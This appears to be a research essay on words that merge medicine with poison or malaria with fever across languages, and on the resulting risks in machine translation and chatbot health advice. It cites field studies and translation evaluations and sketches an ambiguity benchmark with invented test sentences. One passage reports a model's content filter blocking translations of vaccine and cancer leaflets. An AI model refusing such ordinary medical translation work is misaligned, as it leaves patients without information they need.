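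2. *Ask speakers.* For each pair, several speakers say whether people use the word today, whether it really covers both concepts, and whether they feel it has two meanings or one broad one. They also say whether people shorten the compounds.
3. *Rate the harm.* Doctors, pharmacists and poison specialists judge how bad a mix-up would be in each direction.
4. *Write test sentences.* Speakers write some sentences whose context settles the meaning and others that leave it open.

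The second step would probably remove or change many of the candidates. For instance, CLICS gives Thai *khây* for both "fever" and "sick". But Thai has another common word for being ill, *pùay*, and speakers might well say that *khây* alone usually means fever. The merger would then be less dangerous than it looks in the database.

A first pass through the CLICS⁴ counts might sort the pairs like this:

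| Pair | Varieties | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and poison | 15 | Put first, leaving out languages nobody speaks |
| Medicine and tobacco | 4 | Keep, and ask speakers about compounds |
| Fever and sick | 8 | Keep, and ask about everyday use |
| Sick and painful | 1,023 | Set aside the split items, then check the rest |
| Medicine and tree | 24 | Drop, as a mix-up rarely does harm |
| Medicine and twenty | 8 | Drop, as probably a coincidence |

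A developer who began with the most frequent links would start with the wrong words. The two pairs with the largest counts would need either heavy pruning or no further work, while tobacco stays on the list with only four varieties.

For the fourth step, suppose a language has one word for medicine and poison, written here as W. Three invented test sentences might be:

> The nurse gave her W for the cough.  
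> He put W behind the sacks to kill the rats.  
> There is still some W in the cup.

A model should translate the first two without asking, as "medicine" and "poison". These two items keep a model from passing the test by asking about everything. For the third, it should ask what is in the cup or use a phrase that keeps both possibilities open. A fourth kind of item would have the model translate "Keep the poison away from the children" into the language. Speakers would then read the translation and say whether it would lead them to lock away the right bottle.

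Nobody appears to have built such a test from CLICS. Linguists have used the database to study emotion words, body parts and the history of languages, and Rubehn uses it to represent concepts as lists of numbers that a computer can compare. The most similar test is probably DTAiLS, the translation test described earlier, but its words came from translated texts rather than a database of mergers. A safety test would also need to keep the ambiguous sentences that DTAiLS left out, because those are where a model may have to ask what the user means.

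The developer would also have to do much of the database work alone. In *CLICS⁴ as CLLD Web Application*, Tjuka, Forkel and List (2026) write that they won't update the website in its current form again. They explain that each setting they choose is partly arbitrary and may not suit a particular user, so they would rather help people run their own analyses. This works reasonably well for a safety project, which needs different settings from a linguist's. It would keep rare links, drop dead languages and focus mostly on words that people are likely to type into a chatbot.

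The finished test would be better at finding failures than at ruling them out. A dozen sentences might be enough to show that a model always reads W as "medicine". Showing that dangerous mistakes are rare would still take the roughly 1,500 failure-free conversations calculated earlier, and for a language like Aymara, speakers would probably have to write most of them.

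## Where medicine, pesticide and poison share a name

A Tanzanian rice farmer can use one Swahili word, *dawa*, for both the tablets a nurse hands out and the liquid that kills crabs in the field. People who grew up with such a word may never confuse the two, but word lists like those in CLICS can't show whether they do. That evidence has to come from researchers who visited farms and asked.

Many languages build their names for pesticides on the word for medicine:

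| Language | Medicine | Pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | *dawa* | *dawa ya kuua wadudu*, "medicine for killing insects" |
| Hindi | *dawa* | *keetanashak dawa*, "insect-killing medicine" |
| Vietnamese | *thuốc* | *thuốc trừ sâu*, "medicine for getting rid of pests" |
| Khmer | *thnam* | *thnam kimi*, "chemical medicine" |
| Korean | *yak* | *nongyak*, "farm medicine" |
| Sinhala | *behet* | *thel behet*, "medicine oil" |
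| Latin American Spanish | *remedio* | *remedio* on its own, in some farming areas |

The longer names are clear enough, but people shorten them in conversation, often to just the word for medicine. This could cause harm if someone mistakes a pesticide for a medicine, or knows what it is but takes it less seriously because of its reassuring name.

### Do speakers mix them up?

In 2018, researchers interviewed 30 breastfeeding women and held nine group discussions in Haryana, a farming state in northern India. *A mixed-methods study of pesticide exposures in Breastmilk* (Mehta, Sreenivasa and colleagues, 2020) reports that people there described pesticides both as medicine for crops and as poison. In a group of older women, one said, "These medicines are all poison, even then we are compelled to use."

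The women said that families kept pesticides on the farm, away from the house. Several people knew of deaths from swallowing them, and they said they worried about deliberate poisoning. The study mentions nobody who swallowed a pesticide thinking it was a medicine. But the researchers weren't looking for such mistakes, so this is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

The translated interviews also show how an outsider could misunderstand a speaker. In a discussion about farming, one man said, "Because of these tablets and medicines, diseases are occurring." Everyone in the room knew he meant farm chemicals, but someone who read only that sentence in English would probably think he distrusted doctors. A model that receives a single short message has about as little context as that reader.

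*Substances chimiques et peurs alimentaires au Cambodge* (Bureau-Point and Doeurn, 2019) draws on interviews with about a hundred people in Cambodia, including farmers, pesticide sellers and city residents. The Khmer word *thnam* usually means medicine, but one farmer avoided other growers' vegetables because she knew they were sprayed with a lot of *thnam*, so she clearly didn't think it would do her good. *Pesticides uses and risk perceptions*, a talk by Bureau-Point on the same research, reports that the farmers all knew pesticides could affect their health. They tried to protect themselves with masks and to store the products away from children.

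People who use these words every day therefore seem to know which substance they mean. Accidents can still happen, but often for reasons that have little to do with the word. In *Pesticide use among smallholder rice farmers in Tanzania*, Stadlinger, Mmochi and colleagues (2011) describe interviews in Swahili with 84 farmers in the Rufiji delta and 22 in Cheju, on Zanzibar. The Rufiji farmers spoke of "crab medicine" and "coffee medicine" (presumably *dawa* in the original), but called a powder they put in bait for wild hogs "pig poison".

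Most of the Rufiji farmers had never seen their pesticide's original package. They bought small amounts from neighbours or travelling sellers, often in reused water bottles without proper labels. They often used kitchen utensils to mix the pesticide. Of those who answered each question, 68% used no protective gear, 62% saw no risk to health or the environment, and 16% kept pesticides in the house.

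An unlabelled water bottle full of insecticide is dangerous whatever the insecticide is called, and a child who drinks from it probably thinks it's water. The farmers also had few chances to learn about the risks, since nearly half got no safety instructions and written instructions were often only in English. The study can't separate any effect of the name *dawa* from the effects of these conditions.

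Some poisonings involve no confusion about the word. *The Sovereign Poison* (Widger, 2026) recounts a news report about makers of illegal liquor in Sri Lanka who hang a bottle of pesticide above the vat because they believe it makes the drink stronger. Sometimes the bottle spills or falls in, and the makers may knowingly sell the liquor to customers who are unaware of the pesticide.

### Does the name make pesticide seem safer?

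Bureau-Point and Doeurn suspect that a name associated with care and protection helped pesticides sell in Cambodia. They compare the name to the English term "crop protection product". But they found that it didn't stop people from criticising the chemicals.

The most direct support for the idea that a medical name reassures people comes from Karo, in Indonesia. *An investigation of pesticide practices in rural Indonesia* (2025) reports that people there consider pesticides an irreplaceable medicine and use local traditions to deal with any health risks they perceive. The researchers interviewed only six farmers and one discussion group, along with pesticide sellers and agricultural officials. Farmers may also think of pesticides as medicine because the products save their crops, regardless of what they are usually called.

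Vietnamese and Khmer both use a medicine word for pesticide, but awareness of the danger differed widely between surveys of farmers in Vietnam and Cambodia. *Assessment of pesticide use and pesticide residues in vegetables from two provinces* found that only 20% of the farmers surveyed in central Vietnam were aware that pesticides are toxic. *Pesticide Use and Self-Reported Symptoms of Acute Pesticide Poisoning among Aquatic Farmers* found that 91% of the farmers surveyed near Phnom Penh believed that pesticides entered their bodies and damaged their health. If the name had a strong effect, both groups should tend to be unworried. The surveys probably asked different questions, but the gap is too wide for the name to be the main influence on what farmers believe.

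Swahili speakers also differ in how they see pesticides. Most of the Rufiji farmers saw no risk. But in four villages in northern Tanzania, *Occupational Pesticide Exposure Risks and Gendered Experiences Among Women in Horticultural Farms* (2025) found that some of the 46 women studied linked pesticides to skin irritation, breathing problems, cancer and stillbirths.

Knowing the danger didn't always lead to safer habits. The women in northern Tanzania rarely wore protective gear because they couldn't afford it, and some people there stored pesticides in the rooms where they slept. In *Farmers' knowledge, practices and injuries associated with pesticide exposure*, Lekei, Ngowi and London (2014) surveyed 121 heads of household in another part of northern Tanzania and found that farmers who knew how pesticides enter the body were no more likely to store them safely or wear protective gear. So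 even if a harsher name convinced every farmer that pesticides are dangerous, it might not change how they store them.

None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give similar farmers the same product under two names and then check how they store and handle it.

In 1989, Brazil adopted *agrotóxico*, roughly "farm toxin", as the legal term for pesticides, to warn farmers about the danger. *Knowledge, Attitudes, Practices and Biomonitoring of Farmers and Residents Exposed to Pesticides* found that 26% of 112 farmers used the legal term, while most preferred "poison". It concludes that the law's message got through. That is possible, but the paper gives no figures from before 1989, and farmers may have been saying "poison" all along. A 2002 bill proposed replacing *agrotóxico* with "phytosanitary product", on the grounds that the legal term made the chemicals sound bad. Both sides evidently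 thought the name mattered, but that doesn't show that the legal term prevented any poisonings.

### Two plants called *fang ji*

The herbal medicine trade provides much better evidence of harm from a shared name. *Assessment of the Role of Renal Organic Anion Transporters in Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* describes two women who went into hospital in Brussels in 1992 with severe kidney inflammation and soon developed kidney failure. Both had been taking slimming pills for more than a year.

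Doctors found more women with the same illness. According to *An Integrated View of Aristolochic Acid Nephropathy*, the women had all taken pills containing Chinese herbs from one Brussels weight-loss clinic, and their kidney samples showed a similar pattern of scarring. This suggested that the pills were the cause, so researchers analysed them.

The pills were supposed to contain the plant *Stephania tetrandra*, called *han fang ji* in Chinese, but someone had supplied *Aristolochia fangchi*, called *guang fang ji*. Both go by *fang ji* for short. *Aristolochia* contains aristolochic acid, and researchers had known since 1964 that this acid could damage human kidneys. Later tests found it bound to DNA in the patients' kidney tissue, confirming that they had absorbed it.

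*Contribution of biotransformation enzymes to the development of renal injury* puts the Belgian total at about 100 patients, half of whom needed a transplant or, less often, dialysis. The review that describes the first two women gives more than 100 cases for 1998 alone, but that is probably a running total. The paper also records about 170 patients elsewhere in Europe, in Asia and in the United States who had no connection with the clinic.

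The harm continued after patients stopped taking the pills. *Systematic Overview of Aristolochic Acids* reports that more than 40% later developed cancer of the lining of the urinary tract, though that figure probably covers only patients whose kidneys had already failed. *Chinese Herbs Containing Aristolochic Acid Associated with Renal Failure and Urothelial Carcinoma* adds evidence that aristolochic acid was the cause, linking it to the same diseases in Taiwan and, through contaminated food, in farming villages along the Danube.

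Belgium took *Stephania* off the market by the end of 1992. *Stephania* was the plant that should have been in the pills, and a different plant had poisoned people, but the ban was a sensible precaution while nobody could trust suppliers to tell the two apart. *The growing use of herbal medicines* reports that Belgium, Britain, Canada, Australia and Germany have all banned medicines containing aristolochic acids. A ban on a chemical is easier to enforce, because a laboratory can test for the chemical whatever name is on the packet. But bans don't stop every sale. A 75-year-old man in Australia died of kidney failure after taking a product made from *Aristolochia fangchi* root, which he had bought online for psoriasis.

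#### Why the buyer needed the botanical name

Suppose the clinic's buyer had asked the supplier, "Is this *fang ji*?" An honest supplier could have said yes for either plant. Asking what the herb was for wouldn't have reliably distinguished the plants either, because people use both as medicines. The buyer needed to ask, "Is this *Stephania tetrandra* or *Aristolochia fangchi*?"

Even that question works only if the supplier has checked. The reviews call the substitution a mistake, so somebody in the supply chain probably believed the root was *Stephania* and would have said so if asked. A patient who asked the clinic would probably have got the same wrong answer. The buyer should therefore have asked for the botanical name and a laboratory test confirming it.

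A model can make the same mistake in translation. If a Chinese recipe lists *fang ji* and the model translates it as "*Stephania*", the model adds a fact that isn't in the recipe. It should keep *fang ji*, explain that the name can also refer to a plant that causes kidney failure and cancer, and advise the user not to take the herb unless a reliable test has ruled out aristolochic acid.

### What a model should ask

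Suppose a parent sends this invented message in Swahili:

> Mtoto amekunywa dawa. Nifanye nini?  
> "The child has taken the medicine. What should I do?" / "The child has drunk the pesticide. What should I do?"

Swahili speakers use the same verb for drinking a liquid and for taking medicine, so the verb doesn't help. Asking "Is it medicine or poison?" could make things worse. The women in Haryana could truthfully have answered "both", and a Rufiji farmer might have answered "medicine" about an insecticide used on crabs.

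The model should ask about things the parent can see or remember:

1. *Has anyone swallowed it?* This comes first unless the message already answers it, as it does here. If someone has, or may have, the model should tell the user to call a poison centre or the emergency number at once and keep the container to hand. The other questions can wait until the user has called. The person who answers the call will also want to know how much the child swallowed and when.
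2. *What is written on the label?* A photo is best, because the user may not be able to read the language on it. If there is no label, the model can ask who sold the product and whether the seller still has the original package.
3. *What is the active ingredient?* Brand names and everyday names can mislead. Karate and Ninja, two brands that farmers in Rufiji mentioned, contain the same insecticide, while farmers there used "DDT" as a general word for pesticides. For a herb, the model should ask for the botanical name.
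4. *What do you use it for?* A farmer who has never seen a label still knows whether the liquid is for crabs, cattle or a cough.

The third and fourth questions work best together. Malathion, for example, is an insecticide that farmers in Cheju spray on crops, but it is also in some head lice lotions. A user who names only the ingredient could have either product, and neither is safe to drink.

If the parent replies that it is ordinary medicine, the child may still be in danger. Widger recalls a toxicologist saying that any substance can be poisonous in a large enough dose, and a child can easily swallow too many of an adult's tablets. The model should still find out how much the child took.

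Some users can't answer any of these questions, perhaps because all they have is some liquid in an old water bottle. The model should then treat the liquid as a pesticide, because that is the less harmful way to be wrong. It should tell the user not to let anyone drink it and to keep it away from children and food.

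## Where one word covers several illnesses

*Malungo* is the official Chichewa word for malaria in Malawi, but people there also use it for many other feverish illnesses. A mother who writes that her child has *malungo* may not know whether it is malaria, and a doctor may not know either without a blood test. If she can't know, asking which illness she means won't help, so the model needs to ask a question she can answer.

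### What people mean by *malungo*

Launiala and Kulmala (2006) studied how Yao women in rural Malawi understood malaria in pregnancy. They held 34 in-depth interviews, then surveyed 248 women to cross-check the answers. *How much can a KAP survey tell us about people's knowledge, attitudes* (Launiala, 2009) describes the trouble that the word *malungo* caused in the survey.

In the interviews, people described more than ten types of *malungo*, though the types were vague and people did not all recognise the same ones. In the survey that followed, 75% of the women answered no to the question "Are there different kinds of malungo?" Most of the others named only two kinds, normal and severe. Launiala concludes that it is pointless to ask about local ideas of illness in this kind of questionnaire. This is a bad sign for a model's clarifying questions in a chat, which are more like survey questions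 than long interviews.

Translation caused further problems. Launiala's assistants each translated part of the questionnaire from English into Chiyao, the Yao language, then swapped parts and translated them back. They translated *malungo* sometimes as "fever", sometimes as "body pains" and sometimes as "malaria". After returning home, Launiala asked the assistants to translate two questions about fever in pregnancy into English again, and the meaning of both had changed.

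*Understanding Interpretations of and Responses to Childhood Fever in the Chikhwawa District* (Ewing, Tolhurst and colleagues, 2015) draws on 12 group discussions and 22 interviews with parents and other carers in southern Malawi. People there had a separate phrase for fever, *kutentha thupi* ("hot body"), and named several illnesses that cause it, whose symptoms overlapped a good deal. They blamed one of these illnesses, *tsempho*, on broken taboos. Another was *malungo*, a word people sometimes used for malaria and sometimes for any fever.

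English words can be just as unclear. In *Local illness concepts and their relevance for the prevention and control*, Menaca, Pell and colleagues (2013) compared four places in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, interviewing 285 pregnant women as well as relatives, health workers and others. In northern Ghana most people used the local words *paa* and *poa*, but in Kenya and central Ghana they generally used the English word "malaria", and in central Ghana also "fever". At all four sites, the terms people used only partly matched the medical meaning of malaria. Some women said they had malaria when health workers thought they did not, and health workers diagnosed malaria in women who did not recognise their illness as malaria.

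One Kenyan woman diagnosed herself with "malaria" from a single symptom, a rash or itching, which doctors don't count as a sign of the disease. A community leader in central Ghana listed getting malaria among the signs of pregnancy. A model may ask what a user means by *malungo*, but nothing in the English sentence "I have malaria" suggests that the word needs checking.

The meaning also varies from place to place, so a dictionary entry would not solve the problem. MamaYe's *Social and cultural factors affecting uptake of interventions for malaria in pregnancy*, which summarises a review of 37 studies, reports that Malawians linked *malungo* to a common and fairly harmless illness. But the Malawians whom Menaca and colleagues interviewed considered *malungo* the most dangerous problem a pregnant woman could have.

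### The word as a test for malaria

*A pilot study to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of local terminology* (Bisika, 2009) treated the mother's word for an illness as if it were a medical test. In 1996, mothers and other carers in a rice-growing part of Malawi brought 40 sick children under five to mobile clinics and described each illness in their own terms. A laboratory technician then examined a blood smear from each child and found malaria parasites in 24 of them.

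Two figures describe how good such a test is. *Sensitivity* is the share of infected children the test picks out. Carers used the word *malungo* for 10 of the 24 infected children, a sensitivity of 42%. *Specificity* is the share of uninfected children the test leaves out. Carers did not use *malungo* for 15 of the 16 uninfected children, a specificity of 94%.

| Term | Sensitivity | Specificity | Children with parasites, of those given the term |
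|---|---|---|---|
| *malungo* | 42% | 94% | 10 of 11 |
| *kutentha thupi* (hot body) | 21% | 69% | 5 of 10 |
| *kukhosomola* (coughing) | 17% | 81% | 4 of 7 |
| *kutsegula m'mimba* (diarrhoea) | 8% | 88% | 2 of 4 |

Every term had a sensitivity below 50%, so a clinic that relied on any one of them would miss most of the infected children. The counts suggest that Bisika recorded only one term per child, which partly explains the low figures, because each infected child could then count toward only one term's sensitivity. Together, the four terms covered 21 of the 24 infected children, but also 11 of the 16 uninfected children. A clinic that tested every child described by any of the four terms would therefore test 32 of the 40 children.

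The high specificity of *malungo* is more surprising. If the word meant any fever, carers should have used it for more of the uninfected children. If they had used it for 11 of the 40 children at random, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance that at least ten of the 11 had parasites. Perhaps carers noticed something that distinguished malaria from other fevers. But the sample included only 16 uninfected children, so the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%.

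The figure of 10 out of 11 also depends on how common malaria is. In this group, 60% of the children had parasites. If only 10% had them, and the word's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, a child with *malungo* would have about a 43% chance of having parasites instead of 91%. A model therefore can't apply the figure from a rice-growing village to a city, or from the rainy season to the dry season.

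Bisika suggests that health workers could use the terms to decide which children to test or treat. That is reasonable for *malungo*, as long as nobody rules out malaria because a carer didn't use the word. Of the 29 children whose carers did not say *malungo*, 14 had parasites. Bisika also calls the accuracy of *malungo* and "hot body" comparable to that of laboratory tests, but the table doesn't seem to support this. Rapid blood tests are far more sensitive than either term. *Comparative field performance and adherence to test results of four malaria rapid tests* reports sensitivities of 90% to 97% among patients over five in Blantyre, Malawi.

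Blood tests can be wrong too. In *Challenges in Diagnosing and Treating Acutely Febrile Children with Suspected Malaria*, a study in Tanzania, one rapid test had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 98%, but the blood smears at one hospital found only 33% of infections. A parent whose child gets worse after a negative result should therefore take the child back to be seen again. As Bisika points out, a child who tests positive can carry malaria parasites while something else causes the fever.

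### When the word leaves out the worst cases

An illness word can also be narrower than the medical term it seems to match closely. *Local terminology for febrile illnesses in Bagamoyo District, Tanzania and its impact* (Winch, Makemba and colleagues, 1996) reports that many people did not connect the Swahili term *homa ya malaria*, "malaria fever", with severe anaemia, malaria in pregnancy or cerebral malaria in young children. In cerebral malaria, the infection affects the brain and can cause convulsions and coma.

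Suppose a model gives this advice in Swahili: "If your child has *homa ya malaria*, go to a clinic at once." It could fail a family as follows:

1. The child has a fever and then starts to convulse.
2. The parents don't think of convulsions as part of *homa ya malaria*, so they conclude that the child has some other illness.
3. The advice doesn't seem to apply to them.
4. They wait, or look for a treatment for the illness they have in mind, while the malaria gets worse.

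The translation contains no obvious error, and a back-translation would produce "malaria fever". The advice reaches parents of children with ordinary malaria but misses some parents whose children are in the most danger.

Ewing and colleagues describe two such misreadings in Malawi. One child had a fever all night and collapsed in the morning, and the carer thought it was epilepsy. Another carer took a child's fever and collapse for *juni*, an illness the carer likened to tetanus. Both children reached a health facility despite the wrong name. But the researchers interviewed carers whose children were well enough to take part in a survey or had completed treatment, so they would not have heard about a child who died at home.

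People in the same district did know that malaria could be this severe. Every discussion group named collapse as a sign of it, and older women in remote villages spoke of *malungo ali mu ubongo*, or *malungo* in the brain. A parent may know this in general and still not recognise it in a sick child. *Managing Malaria in Under-Five Children in a Rural Malawian Village* (Munthali, 2005) found that ideas about the cause of the illness contributed to delays in getting the right treatment in northern Malawi, as did long distances to health centres and drug shortages.

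The Tanzanian study is 30 years old, and health campaigns may have changed what people there associate with *homa ya malaria*. A model can avoid relying on the term's meaning by describing what parents would see. "If your child has a hot body and shakes, collapses or does not answer you, go to a hospital now" applies whatever the parents call the illness.

### An illness in its own right

All these studies measure the local word against malaria. In *A Chinyanja, Ciyao and Chitumbuka Conception of Malaria*, Nkolokosa (2023) objects that *malungo* is a separate concept with its own causes, and that researchers are wrong to treat it as a poor version of "malaria".

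The main evidence comes from a 2017 government survey of what Malawian women knew about malaria. Interviewers who worked in Chinyanja, another name for Chichewa, asked about *malungo*. Some women said that the illness came from eating immature sugarcane, eating cold *nsima* (a maize dish) or getting soaked in the rain, and researchers took such answers as signs of ignorance. In Chiyao, *malungo* means "knees", and Nkolokosa proposes that the illness name is short for a phrase meaning "shaking in the knees". Someone who comes home soaked and shivering does have *malungo* in that sense, so the women may have correctly answered the question as they understood it.

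The survey found that Tumbuka women in the north knew the most about malaria and Yao women the least. Nkolokosa attributes this partly to vocabulary. Tumbuka speakers now largely say "malaria" instead of their old word for the disease, *phungu*, which younger people take to mean a member of parliament. They therefore heard a question about malaria, while Yao women heard one about shivering. This is plausible, but the Yao women also had less schooling. Asking the same women the question with each word would help separate the two explanations, but Nkolokosa reports no such test.

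Other parts of the argument are weaker. Nkolokosa explains the sugarcane answer as a metaphor that adults use to stop children from picking unripe crops. If so, it doesn't show that the women were right about the cause of *malungo*. Nkolokosa also offers no medical evidence that *malungo* and malaria are separate conditions, but asks researchers to look into this.

*Assessing Readiness for Future Maternal Malaria Vaccines* (Kaur, D'Alessio and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Nkolokosa co-wrote, reports a survey of 305 women at three health centres in southern Malawi. When asked what causes *malungo*, 79% gave only causes that fit malaria, such as mosquitoes, and 4% gave at least one that did not. The rest did not know or gave unclear answers. This could mean that *malungo* now means malaria to most people, but the women were attending antenatal clinics, where they may have heard a lot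 about mosquitoes. A woman who blames mosquitoes for *malungo* may also still use the word for every fever she gets.

The women used *malungo* broadly, for fever, body pains, shivering and painful joints. They also told the researchers that only a hospital can confirm whether an illness is the *malungo* that corresponds to malaria. They therefore knew that they couldn't answer if a model asked whether they had that kind.

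The same survey shows the risk of inventing a more precise term. The researchers wanted to ask about malaria in the placenta, which has no name in the local languages, so they made up a Chichewa phrase for "*malungo* in the placenta". The women replied that only the mother can get *malungo*, not the placenta, so the researchers switched to "*malungo* in pregnancy". A model that made up a similar phrase might never find out that it had confused the reader.

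Nkolokosa's objection is a good reason for a model not to correct a mother who uses the word *malungo*. If the model translates her message for a doctor, it should keep the word and explain that it means a feverish illness that may or may not be malaria. The child still needs a blood test, though. If the rain brought on the shivering, the child will have had an unnecessary finger prick and trip to the clinic, but untreated malaria could kill the child.

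### A child with *malungo* who is shaking

Suppose a mother in Malawi sends this invented message:

> Mwana wanga ali ndi malungo ndipo akunjenjemera. Ndichite chiyani?  
> "My child has *malungo* and is shaking. What should I do?"

The second half of the message is unclear too. The child may be shivering with a chill, which is common with a fever, or having a convulsion, which is an emergency.

The question "Do you mean malaria or fever?" is hard to phrase in Chichewa because *malungo* can translate both words. If the model uses the English word "malaria", the mother still can't tell without a test whether the illness is malaria, and she may agree with whatever the model suggests. In Launiala's survey, women heard 11 statements, and for nine of them fewer than 10% disagreed. All but two of the 248 women agreed that they could trust nurses' advice because nurses are educated. Launiala suspects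 that politeness explains some of this agreement, and a worried mother may be just as reluctant to contradict a model that sounds like a health worker.

Even an honest, well-informed answer would hardly affect the advice. In Bisika's pilot, nearly half of the children whose carers did *not* say *malungo* had parasites. A feverish child in an area with that much malaria needs a blood test whether the mother says "malaria" or "fever", so the question has almost no value in the sense used earlier. Questions about what she can see, or what has already happened, do affect it:

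| Question | Reply | What the model should advise |
|---|---|---|
| Do you mean malaria or fever? | "Malaria" | Blood test today |
| | "Fever" | Blood test today |
| Does the child look at you when you call? | "Yes" | Blood test today, if there are no other danger signs |
| | "No" | Hospital now |
| Has anyone tested the child's blood for malaria? | "Yes, and it was malaria" | Give the full course of medicine from the clinic, and go back if the child gets worse |
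| | "Yes, and it was not malaria" | Ask a health worker to look for another cause |
| | "No" | Blood test today |

With the urgent advice first, the model could write, in Chichewa:

> Go to the nearest hospital or clinic now if your child is hard to wake, cannot drink, vomits everything, or jerks or goes stiff and does not answer you. If none of these is happening, take your child to a clinic for a malaria blood test today. Does your child look at you when you call? Has anyone tested your child's blood?

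The reply describes a convulsion instead of naming it, because a parent who hears the Chichewa word for it may think of epilepsy and decide that the convulsion has nothing to do with the fever. Similarly, for their group discussions, Ewing and colleagues told fieldworkers to ask about "hot body" when they meant fever in general, so that the question did not suggest a disease.

The mother may misjudge what she sees. For example, a child who has just stopped convulsing can look merely asleep. If her reply is unclear, the model should assume the worse possibility and tell her to take the child to hospital.

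The question about the blood test is also useful when the user writes in English. If a user in Kenya writes "I have malaria", the model can ask whether a blood test showed it. Asking this doesn't imply that the user chose the wrong word, and the user can usually answer yes or no easily.

### Convulsions, clots and weak hearts

Illness words in other languages raise the same problem, though the user can sometimes easily supply the missing fact. Yoruba speakers in Nigeria use *gìrì* for temporary jerking of the body, including convulsions in children. *Community perceptions of pre-eclampsia and eclampsia in Ogun State, Nigeria* reports that some people also use it for eclampsia, the convulsions that can follow dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. Yoruba has a longer phrase, *gìrì âlábôyún*, for convulsions in pregnancy, but speakers don't always use it.

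If a user writes that his wife has *gìrì*, the model should tell him to get emergency help. It should also ask him whether she is pregnant or has recently given birth. He can answer without knowing what eclampsia is, and his answer matters to whoever treats her because eclampsia and epilepsy need different treatment.

In Brazil the risk comes from a word that looks like a precise medical term. *Different words for stroke* describes interviews in the north-east of the country with 1,475 people, who heard about an elderly person with sudden paralysis on one side and slurred speech. Of these, 1,220 recognised a stroke, which they called *AVC* (the medical abbreviation), *derrame* ("spillage") or *trombose* ("thrombosis").

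People who used the three names did not differ in what they said they would do, so *trombose* seems to work well enough among neighbours. The researchers worry about how doctors and ambulance staff react to the word, but they did not test this. In medical English, a thrombosis is a blood clot in a vessel, often in the leg, so a model that translates *trombose* as "thrombosis" could make a stroke sound less urgent. The model should tell the user to call an ambulance if one side of the face or body is weak or speech is slurred, and ask when the symptoms began.

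A name that mentions the affected organ might prevent some confusion. In *Stroke knowledge and awareness among adults in the West Bank*, 93.4% of participants knew that a stroke affects the brain. The researchers suggest that the Arabic term, *sakta demagheya*, helped because its second word refers to the brain. But in surveys they cite from Oman and Lebanon, where people also speak Arabic, only 24.8% and 37% knew this. Those surveys may have worded the question differently, or the name may help less than the researchers think.

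The Amharic phrase *lebe dikam*, literally "weakened heart", is closer to *malungo*. According to *Awareness of heart disease and associated health behaviours in a developing country*, people have traditionally used it for any heart problem. A user whose father has *lebe dikam* probably can't say whether it is heart failure or a heart attack, but can say whether he has chest pain or trouble breathing right now. Only a few of the patients in that study recognised chest pain as a symptom of heart disease, so the user may not think to mention it, and the model should ask about it directly.

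## How often machine translation misleads patients

A doctor who doesn't read Chichewa may see a mother's message about *malungo* only in machine translation, and the mother may read the doctor's reply the same way. If translation software misled people rarely enough, a model could trust its best guess about such a word and spare her a question. In the example of the parent's bottle, guessing "medicine" was better than asking only if the guess was wrong less than once in 500 times.

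Researchers usually count *clinically harmful errors*, translation errors that reviewers judge could injure a patient or delay care. The main studies didn't follow patients after they went home to see whether a bad translation hurt them.

### Early tests of Google Translate

Much of the early work looked at discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home from an emergency department. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues, in which professional translators checked Google Translate's Spanish and Chinese. They found 8% of the Spanish sentences and 19% of the Chinese sentences inaccurate, and judged 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese potentially harmful. If errors fell at random, a ten-sentence sheet in Chinese would have had a 57% chance of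 containing at least one potentially harmful sentence.

Taira and colleagues then tested translations of 20 common phrases into seven languages. They asked 20 native speakers who didn't work in health care to explain each translation in English. The translations kept the meaning in 82.5% of the 400 cases, ranging from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian, with Farsi at 67.5%. The Armenian figure is rough because only two people judged those translations.

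Some of the errors were absurd, such as an Armenian translation that turned advice to take over-the-counter ibuprofen into advice to take an anti-tank missile. Others seem to occur because one English word covers meanings that other languages express with different words. English uses "blow" for wind, noses and explosives, and when translating "Do not blow your nose", the software chose a Chinese character more often used for wind and a Farsi verb for exploding. Patients would probably notice that something was wrong with these sentences, but they could miss a wrong word that reads naturally.

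### Newer models translating from English

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Emergency doctors wrote four sets of discharge instructions, for abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. Each tool translated all four into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional medical translator per language then scored the translations without knowing which tool had produced them.

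On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The only clear difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. The translators found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's output and five in that of Copilot and Google Translate, though the paper is unclear on whether that means five each or five in total. All were in Albanian or Portuguese. Typical problems were abbreviations that the tool mistranslated or left unexplained, and wording that might lead a patient to misread a symptom or delay the next step in their care.

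Finding no harmful errors is a good result, but the test was small. Four sets of five to seven sentences in three languages come to about 70 sentences, and a tool that made a harmful error in 4% of sentences would have about a 5% chance of making none in 70. The researchers also used the versions available in September 2024, which are now well out of date.

It also matters what patients would receive without machine translation. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English got discharge instructions in that language. Most of the rest would presumably have had only English instructions without a machine translation.

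*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The models translated 22 vaccine and cancer leaflets into eight languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which have far less text online. Kimi K2's content filter blocked two translations, leaving 702.

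Each model translated its own translations back into English, and a program called LaBSE compared the results with the original text. No human rated the translations. LaBSE turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are, with 1 as the highest score. The models averaged between 0.921 and 0.987. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Tagalog 0.950, much the same as Spanish at 0.954. A 2024 study had found significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish, so newer models are probably much better.

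The researchers also put professional translations through the same process, and these scored only 0.92 to 0.94, lower than both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The score probably favors literal translations, which change little when translated back into English, though the models may instead translate leaflets better than professionals do.

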